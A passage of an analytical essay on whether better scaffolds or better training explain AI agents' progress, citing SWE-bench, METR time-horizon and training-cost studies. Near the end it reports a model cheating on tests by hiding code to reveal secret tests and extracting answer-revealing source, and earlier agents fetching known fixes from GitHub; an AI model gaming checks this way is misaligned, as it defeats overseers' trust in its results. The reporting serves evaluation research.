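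Building a basic wrapper already took almost no work in spring 2023, so it could hardly have become much easier since. Nakajima's few hours and Ptacek's half-hour experiments are both negligible next to the work that goes into almost any piece of commercial software. Yet the agents improved from muddling a list of five tutorials to translating half a million lines of code. That improvement must have come from better models, better scaffolds, more money spent on running them, or some mixture of these.

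Converting a service into an agent takes more work when someone has to depend on the result. Sumner had a ready-made scaffold and still spent 11 days adapting it to a single job, in a field where programs can check much of the work. The companies have not published what Claude Code, Codex or Operator cost to develop, so the table can't show how much more a general product needs. The table also contains no unitary agent, although OpenClaw comes close to being one.

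## How much the scaffold adds

Researchers can isolate the scaffold's contribution to an agent's success by running one model in two scaffolds on the same tasks, though the agents in these comparisons are all bounded. If a capable agent needs an elaborate scaffold, converting an AI service into such an agent may take substantial work, even though a basic loop takes almost none.

### An interface built for models

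Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, found that a better interface helped a great deal. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, which gives an agent a bug report and the code from a real Python project, then runs tests on the agent's fix. GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% of the tasks with a plain Linux shell and 18.0% with SWE-agent, a scaffold that adds special commands to the shell. The shell agent solved only 7.3% without a worked example in the prompt.

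One SWE-agent command displays a file 100 lines at a time. Another replaces a range of lines, but discards the edit if a syntax checker finds a new error. A third searches the project and returns at most 50 results. When Yang and colleagues removed the edit command, the success rate fell from 18.0% to 10.3%. When they showed the model whole files, it fell to 12.7%. Adding a tool can also make an agent worse. With a search tool that presents one result at a time, like those in editors for people, the agent solved 12.0% of tasks, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool. It did worse because it tended to look through every result and use up its budget.

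These results come from a single model, and Yang and colleagues had developed the interface for that model. The difference between the shell and SWE-agent is 21 tasks out of 300. The basic loop also contributed a lot, since GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% of tasks when a retrieval program selected the files and the model had to write a fix in one answer.

In July 2025 members of the same team released mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and gives the model only a shell. It was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked, and solved 65% of them with Claude 4 Sonnet and later over 74% with a newer model. SWE-bench uses it to compare models because other entries on its leaderboard use different scaffolds.

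A program this short was enough to solve most of the tasks. But Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected leaderboard results in *Beyond the Model* showing that fuller scaffolds still did better with the same models. OpenHands, in the last column, is an open-source coding agent with many more features.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 62.4% | 66.4% |
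| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 69.0% | 70.4% |

With the newer model, the fuller scaffolds' advantage fell by more than half, to between 4 and 6 percentage points. Different teams submitted these entries and may have used different settings, so the scaffold may not account for the whole difference.

### Flaws in the benchmark

The research organisation Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. It had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

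Faulty tests probably affect all scaffolds about equally. Prior exposure is a bigger problem for comparing scaffolds, because a model that remembers a fix needs little help from its scaffold. Internet access causes a similar problem. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the project's own fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' network access.

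That doesn't remove what a model learned in training. OpenAI's figure implies about 82 tasks with faulty tests. In Liu and Han's offline runs, Claude Opus 5.5 failed only about 34 of 492 tasks with Claude Code. Unless someone repaired the tests in the meantime, the model must have passed dozens of tasks whose tests can reject a correct fix. It may have guessed what those tests required or remembered it from training. Either way, the benchmark could make scaffolds look less important than they are on unfamiliar code.

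### Simple loops and commercial products

In February 2026 METR published a comparison of scaffolds on its own set of tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold that asks the model for advice before each step, has it propose several actions, and carries out the action rated highest in further model calls.

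METR used bootstrap samples to judge how far the results depended on the particular tasks. Suppose a test has 100 tasks. A computer draws 100 times from the list at random and puts each task back after drawing it, so some tasks appear more than once and others don't appear. The resulting list is one bootstrap sample. The computer calculates both time horizons from the sample and repeats the process many times. For *B* samples, the reported share is

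share = (number of samples in which the first scaffold has the longer horizon) / B.

METR found no statistically significant difference between Claude Code and the simple loop, or between Codex and Triframe. Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. A share near 50% favours neither scaffold, and a difference is usually considered significant if the share is above about 97.5% or below about 2.5%.

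The two results have different implications for elaborate scaffolds. Claude Code is more complicated than the loop it failed to beat. But METR describes Codex as a simple loop with a better file editor, so the GPT-5 result, if anything, favors the more elaborate scaffold that Codex was compared with.

The two horizons could also differ considerably despite the share of 50.7%, because the test is noisy. METR raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens and the horizon barely changed, so a lack of tokens probably wasn't the problem. METR didn't try GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might suit Codex better. People usually work alongside these products, but METR's tasks had no user, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more.

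Liu and Han provide a stronger test, because they measured how much scores vary when the same model and scaffold are run again. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source product, and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an exact repeat changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%.

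On the easier tasks, which four of the models attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2). Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent, but scores this high leave little room for a scaffold to help. On the 45 hardest tasks, it solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

This counts against Alfour's claim that coding products owe their advantage mainly to scaffolding, at least for repairing code. Some models were exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B solved 8 to 9 percentage points fewer of the easier tasks in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably because OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue after a response reaches the length limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in both of its runs with OpenCode, compared with 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent.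 A scaffold chosen from one model's results could easily be the wrong choice for another.

### Larger differences outside bug repair

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found much larger gaps on a test of general assistant work, such as searching the web and reading files. He compared a ReAct loop with two more structured scaffolds. In one, the same model acts as planner, actor and rater. In the other, the model writes a plan and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. After publishing his predictions, he gave five models 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts at each.

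The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold on the harder questions, in percentage points. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's service stopped some of the Claude runs, so Starace calculated each gap twice, once counting those runs as wrong and once excluding them.

| Model | Affected runs counted as wrong | Affected runs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
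| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Opus scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater and 56% with ReAct, a gap of 28 points. The fault mostly affected the structured scaffolds, so counting the affected runs as wrong marks those scaffolds down for a technical problem. But leaving the runs out could make the same scaffolds look better than they are, if the fault tended to occur on difficult questions. The effect for Opus may well lie between the estimates with and without those runs.

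Starace expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds. With the affected runs left out, this was true of the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of all, but GPT-5.5 had a small one, so a strong model doesn't always need an elaborate scaffold even on those questions.

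A difference in tools makes the comparison with ReAct hard to interpret. The ReAct agent had to operate a web browser and had no text editor, while the two structured scaffolds had a web search tool and an editor. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, against 8.8 and 6.4 for the others, and the browser may be part of the reason. The structured scaffolds had identical tools, and in Starace's statistical model they have almost the same advantage over ReAct for Opus. So nearly all of the large gap is between agents that differed in both their tools and their loop. Better tools are still part of a scaffold, but they may be much easier to add than a system of planners and raters.

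Extra structure could also lower accuracy. On the easier questions, Haiku got 22.6% right when it had to write a plan first, about half its score with its best scaffold.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, reported an even larger gap in September 2026, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test consists of interactive environments whose rules the player must discover. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare GPT-6 Astra with other models.

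The two scores came out on the same day, so a newer model doesn't explain the 37-point gap, and the scaffold plainly mattered. It is less clear that an outside programmer could have achieved the same gain cheaply, because OpenAI designed the features and may have trained Astra to use them. If it did, part of the apparent scaffold effect came from training. Astra's lower score was also far above the 0.5% that the best model had achieved around the test's release in March.

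### More tokens without more success

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, reported small differences between scaffolds in success but very large ones in token use. Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once each.

| Scaffold | Solved, Qwen | Solved, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
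|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

With so few tasks, even the largest difference in success rate, 8 percentage points, is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0 to 18 points.

Vats and Golev conclude that the choice of scaffold can change token use by a factor of about 40, but Goose's token counts look too low. With Qwen, Goose averages about 750 tokens per turn, compared with roughly 16,000 for OpenHands-SDK. Resending the instructions and history on every turn would normally take far more than 750. Goose reports only a total, which may leave out much of the repeated text. Vats and Golev say that differences in token accounting may contribute to the gap, though they consider the ratio robust. They counted tokens the same way for OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, which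 differ by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

Liu and Han calculated costs from each run's tokens and found that the most expensive scaffold cost between 3% and about 300% more than the cheapest, depending on the model. A shorter scaffold isn't always cheaper to run. The instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and only 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and used more tokens overall in mini-SWE-agent.

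Further work on a scaffold doesn't necessarily make its agent more successful. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. They ran each release twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, always with the same open model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct.

The success rate varied between 23% and 39% across releases, with no statistically significant trend, and one of the earliest releases had the highest rate. Token use rose from an average of about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The starting prompt grew by 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns. In one release, developers rewrote the search tools and changed how tool results went back to the model. Token use rose by 52% from the previous release, while the success rate stayed at 26%.

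The study covers one product and one fairly weak model, and each attempt had a ten-minute limit. Many of the changes also had purposes that a bug-repair test can't measure, such as supporting more interface languages. So the flat success rate is poor evidence that developers can't improve a scaffold when they try. It does show that months of work on a product may add nothing to its success on this kind of task.

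### Why the results differ

How much the scaffold adds depends partly on the type of task. Hu and colleagues tested ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of repair tasks, OpenCode's lead was about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model and 2.67 for the strongest. The strongest DeepSeek model scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent.

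ProgramBench, which requires the agent to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, gave a different result. On its 200 tasks, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9% in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7% in OpenCode and 52.3% in Claude Code. The strongest DeepSeek model gained between 7 and 8 points from the fuller scaffolds, but weaker models didn't benefit consistently.

A bug report narrows down what an agent has to do, but an agent copying a whole program must decide what to investigate and when it knows enough to start writing. In one attempt to reproduce jq, a tool for processing structured data, an agent using the mini-SWE-agent scaffold ran the original program 133 times, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. With a modified scaffold, the agent ran the original 43 times, and its copy passed 68%. In another task, the modified scaffold made the agent investigate more, and the score rose from 62%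 to 75%.

Hu and colleagues built the modified scaffold by adding five kinds of component to mini-SWE-agent. Sub-agents with jobs specific to ProgramBench, such as comparing the two programs' behaviour, raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 5.9 points when added alone. Sub-agents with general roles, such as designing the architecture, lowered the score. With all the components, the scaffold achieved about four fifths of Claude Code's advantage over mini-SWE-agent, which means that much of the gain didn't require a full commercial product.

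Models also differ in the tools they can use. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the loop fixed and changed its parts. The table shows how often four models solved SWE-bench Verified tasks with and without special tools for files, searches and web pages.

| Model | Shell only | Shell and special tools |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3, 30 billion parameters | 10.2% | 25.2% |
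| Nemotron-3, 120 billion | 42.4% | 44.0% |
| Nemotron-3, 550 billion | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, 128 billion | 45.4% | 68.6% |

In the shell-only scaffold, the smallest Nemotron model kept calling tools that didn't exist, because it repeated calls it had learned in training. The largest could combine several operations in one shell command, and it cost about half as much to run without the special tools as with them. With those tools, Mistral's model solved slightly more tasks than the largest Nemotron model, but without them it did far worse. Whether a minimal scaffold is enough therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a broader comparison, Harness-Bench, in which weaker models were more sensitive to their scaffolds. Mistral's result and Starace's result for Opus show that this doesn't always hold.

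Context management matters most when the history no longer fits in the model's context window. With a 32,000-token window, the largest Nemotron model solved 6.4% of the tasks when the scaffold let the history overflow, and between 51% and 58% when it shortened the history. With a 128,000-token window, the model solved 59.8% without shortening and between 65% and 67% with it. Shortening can also discard information the agent needs. When Hu and colleagues added it to mini-SWE-agent, ProgramBench scores fell by 4 to 5 points. The ARC-AGI-3 gap may likewise come from how well each harness preserved what Astra had already discovered.

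Some of the remaining disagreement may come from whether the models could reason before answering. Both Starace and Hu and colleagues turned this reasoning off, and both found that structured scaffolds sometimes helped a lot. A scaffold that makes a model plan could be replacing some of that reasoning. Liu and Han have a little evidence for this. When they turned off reasoning for one small Qwen model, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the two fuller products. This was one model on 45 tasks, so chance could explain much of the difference.

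Finally, some scaffolds do better because someone has adapted them to a particular model or test. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. They also cite a study in which models trained on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-5 scored 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with Codex on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. METR found no such advantage for Codex, but it compared Codex with Triframe, a scaffold METR originally developed for an OpenAI reasoning model. Codex may have an advantage over a simple loop such as mini-SWE-agent but not over a scaffold suited to the model.

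### Good enough or best

Whether a cheap scaffold works is a different question from whether any other scaffold works better. Let S(m, h) be the success rate of model *m* in scaffold *h*, let *h₀* be a cheap scaffold, and let *s* be the success rate at which the agent becomes useful. A cheap scaffold works if

S(m, h₀) ≥ s,

and no scaffold works better if

S(m, h₀) ≥ S(m, h) for every h.

One simple scaffold that does well enough establishes the first claim. For code repair, mini-SWE-agent's results make that claim convincing, even allowing for a flawed benchmark. Researchers can't establish the second claim by comparing a few scaffolds, because an untried one may be better. A single better scaffold refutes it for a given model and task, as the fuller scaffolds did on ProgramBench.

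A better scaffold can exist without being worth its price. If it costs *C* more to build, raises the success rate by *g*, and each additional success is worth *v*, it pays for itself after

n = C / (gv)

tasks, ignoring any difference in running cost. Suppose that the extra work costs $500,000, raises success by 8 percentage points, and each additional success is worth $5 (illustrative figures). The developer then needs 1.25 million tasks to recover the money. A programmer who wants help with one project would do better to use the short loop, while a company with many customers may have good reason to build the elaborate scaffold.

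Companies put a lot of work into their scaffolds. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted 3,812 commits (recorded sets of changes) from 358 contributors to the public code of Codex in 293 days. OpenCode had 9,521 from 454 contributors in 278 days. These counts don't measure how many hours the work took, or how much of it was meant to make the agents more successful rather than easier or safer to use. But they indicate that turning a model into an agent takes far more work with a maintained product than with a 100-line program, even where the two solve nearly the same share of bugs.

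## What it costs to train a model to act

The loop around a language model has changed little since 2023, yet agents can now finish much longer tasks. METR's time horizons are the best long record for judging whether better scaffolds or better training explain the change, because METR has measured several generations of models with fairly simple scaffolds.

### From minutes to hours

METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks, and times them. It then has an agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

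p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it can run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

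In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates for 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. Five of them show the trend.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32 to 106 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min | 74 to 201 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min | 117 to 480 min |
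| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 min | 170 to 729 min |

Opus 4.5's horizon was about 91 times GPT-4's. The horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series from 2019. It doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024.

These figures were slightly wrong because METR's fitting program included a penalty that made every curve too flat, which raised the strongest models' horizons. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. Opus 4.5's horizon fell to about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took the value from METR's data file in October. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes.

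The figure for Opus 4.6 is much less certain than the older ones because the model can do nearly everything in the test. Only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. METR had timed people on just five of those 31, and the times for the rest are estimates. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Passing every task shorter than 15 minutes would have lowered the model's horizon from twelve hours to nine. This is because it sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the program can only fit those failures by flattening the curve, which moves the halfway point towards longer tasks.

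METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It has since released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Some critics doubt that horizons of any length mean much. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small and biased sample. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show agents managing only far shorter tasks in real research. These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as half a day of a professional's work. They matter less for comparing models, since GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 were tested on the same kind of task and measured against the same human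 times. Even the lower bound of Opus 4.6's interval is more than 40 times the upper bound of GPT-4's.

### Whether the scaffold could explain the rise

Let H(m, s) be the horizon of model *m* in scaffold *s*. The improvement from an old agent (m₀, s₀) to a new one (m₁, s₁) then splits into two factors:

H(m₁, s₁) / H(m₀, s₀) = [H(m₁, s₀) / H(m₀, s₀)] × [H(m₁, s₁) / H(m₁, s₀)].

The left-hand bracket is the gain from switching to the new model in the old scaffold, and the right-hand bracket is the further gain from moving the new model to the new scaffold. A controlled experiment would run both models in both scaffolds. METR didn't design its series that way, but the series includes some of the necessary runs.

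Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that most models ran in the same METR scaffold, with slight changes for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. In late 2025 and early 2026, METR moved its tests to Inspect, a free program from the UK's AI Security Institute, and ran five models in both set-ups on the older tasks. GPT-4o's time horizon changed most in proportion, falling from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Opus 4.5's fell from 289 minutes to 270. If a scaffold effect as large as GPT-4o's, a factor of about 1.5, contributed to the 91-fold rise, the models would still account for a factor of about 60.

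METR also ran a test close to the missing case of an old model in a recent scaffold. In its new set-up, a simple loop from 2026, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.6 minutes. The loop evidently did not turn GPT-4 into a modern agent, although a scaffold designed around its weaknesses might have done better.

A poorly matched scaffold can matter more than these comparisons suggest. METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in its usual scaffold, but under an hour in a preliminary test with Codex, the product the model is named after. The two tests didn't use exactly the same tasks, and METR suspected that Codex suited a different way of working. The horizons differed by a factor of more than 2.7, which is large enough to matter when choosing a scaffold but small compared with the rise since GPT-4.

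The comparison is only suggestive because other things changed along with the models. METR picks a scaffold for each new model and adjusts it to remove spurious failures, so later models may have had scaffolds that suited them better. Later models also had larger token budgets. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could use 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's highest budget at the time, although it gained little beyond 5 million. GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 also differ in size and data as well as in how much they were trained to act, so we can't tell from the series which part of training helped.

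Other evidence suggests that models improved through practice. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that developers of all the major general-purpose models now used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, and that the year's gains had come largely without larger training runs. OpenAI told METR that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's abilities were consistent with the growth in "effective training compute", a measure that usually counts better methods as well as more computation. METR didn't verify this.

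The gains are also uneven in a way that a wrapper doesn't explain well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. In METR's latest tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent can use the same wrapper to write an essay as to fix a bug, so if the wrapper were the main cause of the gains, I would expect the two kinds of work to have improved more evenly.

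### How a model learns from its own attempts

In reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, the model practises in the agent loop. The developer needs a task, an automatic check, and an environment, which is a set of files or programs that the model can act on and the developer can reset. In the example of the shop with the wrong discount, the environment could be a copy of the shop's code, the task would be to fix the failing test, and the check would run all 12 tests.

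Training then repeats the same steps:

1. The model attempts the task several times, each time in a fresh copy of the environment. Its outputs are partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. The check gives each attempt a reward, say 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

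In a simple version of the method, the adjustment is proportional to

Σ_i (r_i − r̄) Σ_t ∇ log π(a_{i,t} | c_{i,t}),

where r_i is the reward for attempt *i*, r̄ is the group's average, and π is the model's probability of taking action *a* in context *c*, as in ReAct. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Every action in the two successes gets a push of 0.75, and every action in the six failures gets a push of 0.25 the other way.

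This is a crude way to assign credit. In a failed attempt, the model may have opened the right file and made one mistake at the end, but the program discourages all its actions equally. Good habits are reinforced overall only because they appear more often in successes than in failures over a very large number of attempts.

A group teaches nothing if all its attempts pass or all fail, because every reward then equals the average. If the model has a probability *p* of success and makes *G* attempts, the chance of a useful group is

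1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With eight attempts per group and a 25% success rate, about 90% of groups are useful, so each useful group takes about nine attempts. With a 1% success rate, fewer than 8% are useful, and each takes about 100 attempts. A developer therefore can't cheaply teach a weak model to do long tasks just by letting it try. The model must already succeed sometimes, and it gets that ability from expensive earlier training. This supports Barnett's picture of a large fixed cost that makes later steps cheap.

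A model that has already learned from text needs far fewer steps to learn to recover from an error or to run the tests before it stops. This partly answers Barak's objection that acting is too slow to be the main source of intelligence.

The check is the weak point because training rewards whatever passes it, including cheating. In tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating than for any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR thinks that prompts also affect how often models cheat, and it doesn't trace the behaviour to a particular part of OpenAI's training. But in a training environment with the same flaws, each of these tricks would earn a full reward, and the model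 would learn to use them more. Environments that resist such tricks take more work to build.

### What the practice costs

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published some of the few detailed figures on training costs. It reported that turning its V3 model into R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, cost about $294,000. V3 had cost about $5.6 million, so the extra training added roughly 5%. Both figures cover only computing time for the main runs, not salaries or earlier experiments. R1 was also trained mostly on problems with one final answer, which are cheaper to run than tasks with dozens of actions.

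By December 2025 the share had grown. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the company's report on a later model, puts the computing budget for post-training at more than 10% of the budget for the original training. Post-training included practice on agent tasks in more than 1,800 artificial environments. In 2023 Barak had assumed that about 0.1% of the computation went into turning a text predictor into a chatbot. DeepSeek's share is roughly a hundred times larger, though the two figures come from different companies and don't cover quite the same work.

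Developers may also find it harder to sustain such rapid gains from post-training as its cost grows relative to that of the original training. If post-training costs 1% as much as the original training, doing ten times as much of it adds 9% of the original cost. If it costs 10% as much, the same increase adds 90%.

Training a model to act requires paying for environments as well as computing time. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic may not have spent that much, and the sum would cover many kinds of work. Still, if the company considered such a budget, it evidently did not think a good loop around an existing model was enough. The few minutes that Ptacek's readers need to write an agent do not include any of this training cost.

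### Fine-tuning a small model

Outside the large companies, people have trained capable agents for very little money. *SWE-smith* (2025), by several of SWE-agent's developers, describes a way to mass-produce practice tasks. A program or a language model introduces bugs into a working Python project, and the bugs that make an existing test fail are kept. The method produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects for roughly $1,400.

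They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models attempt some of these tasks, and fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on about 5,000 of the successful runs. The model learned to imitate the runs, as PaLM had done in the ReAct experiments. It solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, the best result for an open model at the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 62.4% on the leaderboard with the SWE-agent scaffold, so the cheaply trained model reached almost two thirds of that score.

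Reinforcement learning can be affordable on this scale too. DeepSWE, another open agent from 2025, is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 4,500 repair tasks, using 64 processors for six days. The training raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified from about 23% to 42%. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor per hour, the run would cost about $18,000.

Neither team paid for everything its agent depends on. Both started from models that Alibaba had trained. SWE-smith's $1,400 paid for a set of tasks, while the example runs showing how to solve them came largely from Anthropic's model. Both agents also do only one kind of job, for which good tests already exist. Turning a model into a bounded agent for a narrow job can therefore be cheap, even with training, provided that someone else has already made a general model and, for imitation, a better agent to copy.

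Davidson, Denain and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2023, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed methods for improving a trained model, including tool use, prompting, scaffolds and fine-tuning. They measured each method's "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more training computation an unimproved model would need to perform as well as the improved one. The gain was more than 5 for most of the methods and more than 20 for some. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

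On those figures, a developer who had spent $100 million on a model could spend less than $1 million more and get what would otherwise have taken $500 million, but only on the task in question. A method that helps with mathematics may do nothing for web browsing, and the gains from two methods don't necessarily multiply. Davidson and colleagues also drew on other people's published results instead of running experiments. Their review describes 2023 well, when hardly anyone had tried to push these methods very far. A company may spend more on post-training because each dollar has bought so much, so the increase in DeepSeek's spending since then doesn't contradict the review.

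### AI services in the work of building agents

Drexler claimed that strong AI services would lower the barrier to building unitary agents. Nobody has yet built a unitary agent in his sense, so the claim cannot be tested directly. Indirect evidence comes from how much of the work AI services now do in building bounded agents, since building a unitary agent would require most of the same work.

Language models can write scaffolds. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), Hu, Lu and Clune had one language model program new agents. It tested each design on a set of problems, saved the design with its score, and reviewed the saved designs before writing the next one. The best designs beat those made by hand by 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4 points on a mathematics test. Many of them combined familiar ideas, such as asking several copies of a model for an answer and having another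 copy criticise the results.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), partly by the same researchers, applied this to a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. Over 80 rounds, the agent's success rate on a sample of SWE-bench tasks rose from 20% to 50%. The agent gave itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to generate several fixes and choose between them. SWE-agent's developers had already built such editing tools by hand and found that they helped, so part of the gain was catching up with human designers. A run took about two weeks and a lot of paid model use, which makes the method more expensive than copying a good scaffold.

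An agent that rewrites its own code shares only that feature with the unitary agent Drexler argued against. The researchers set its goal, its language model stayed the same, and the process stopped after a fixed number of rounds. Automatic design can also be less experimental, as when Sumner had Claude edit the Bun workflows.

AI services also produce training tasks, as SWE-smith and DeepSeek's artificial environments show. They do this well when an existing program can check the results, but they seem much worse at deciding what is worth testing. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider a single one useful. Designing an evaluation is close to designing a training environment, since both require a task and a way to score it. However, METR was looking for one good idea, while a training set can include thousands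 of dull tasks, and this stricter standard may explain some of the difference.

Laboratories have begun to report how much of their own research agents can do, including some of the coding. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October 2026 agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. For three kinds of work the report gives separate rates:

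| Work | Estimated success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI measured these rates on its own tasks and has an interest in the result, though the low figures for coding don't seem to serve that interest. The rates suggest that an agent can already watch over much of a training run but usually can't set one up alone. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents per day in October, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000. OpenAI pays less than the public price for its own models, but on these figures AI services may make training faster without making it cheaper.

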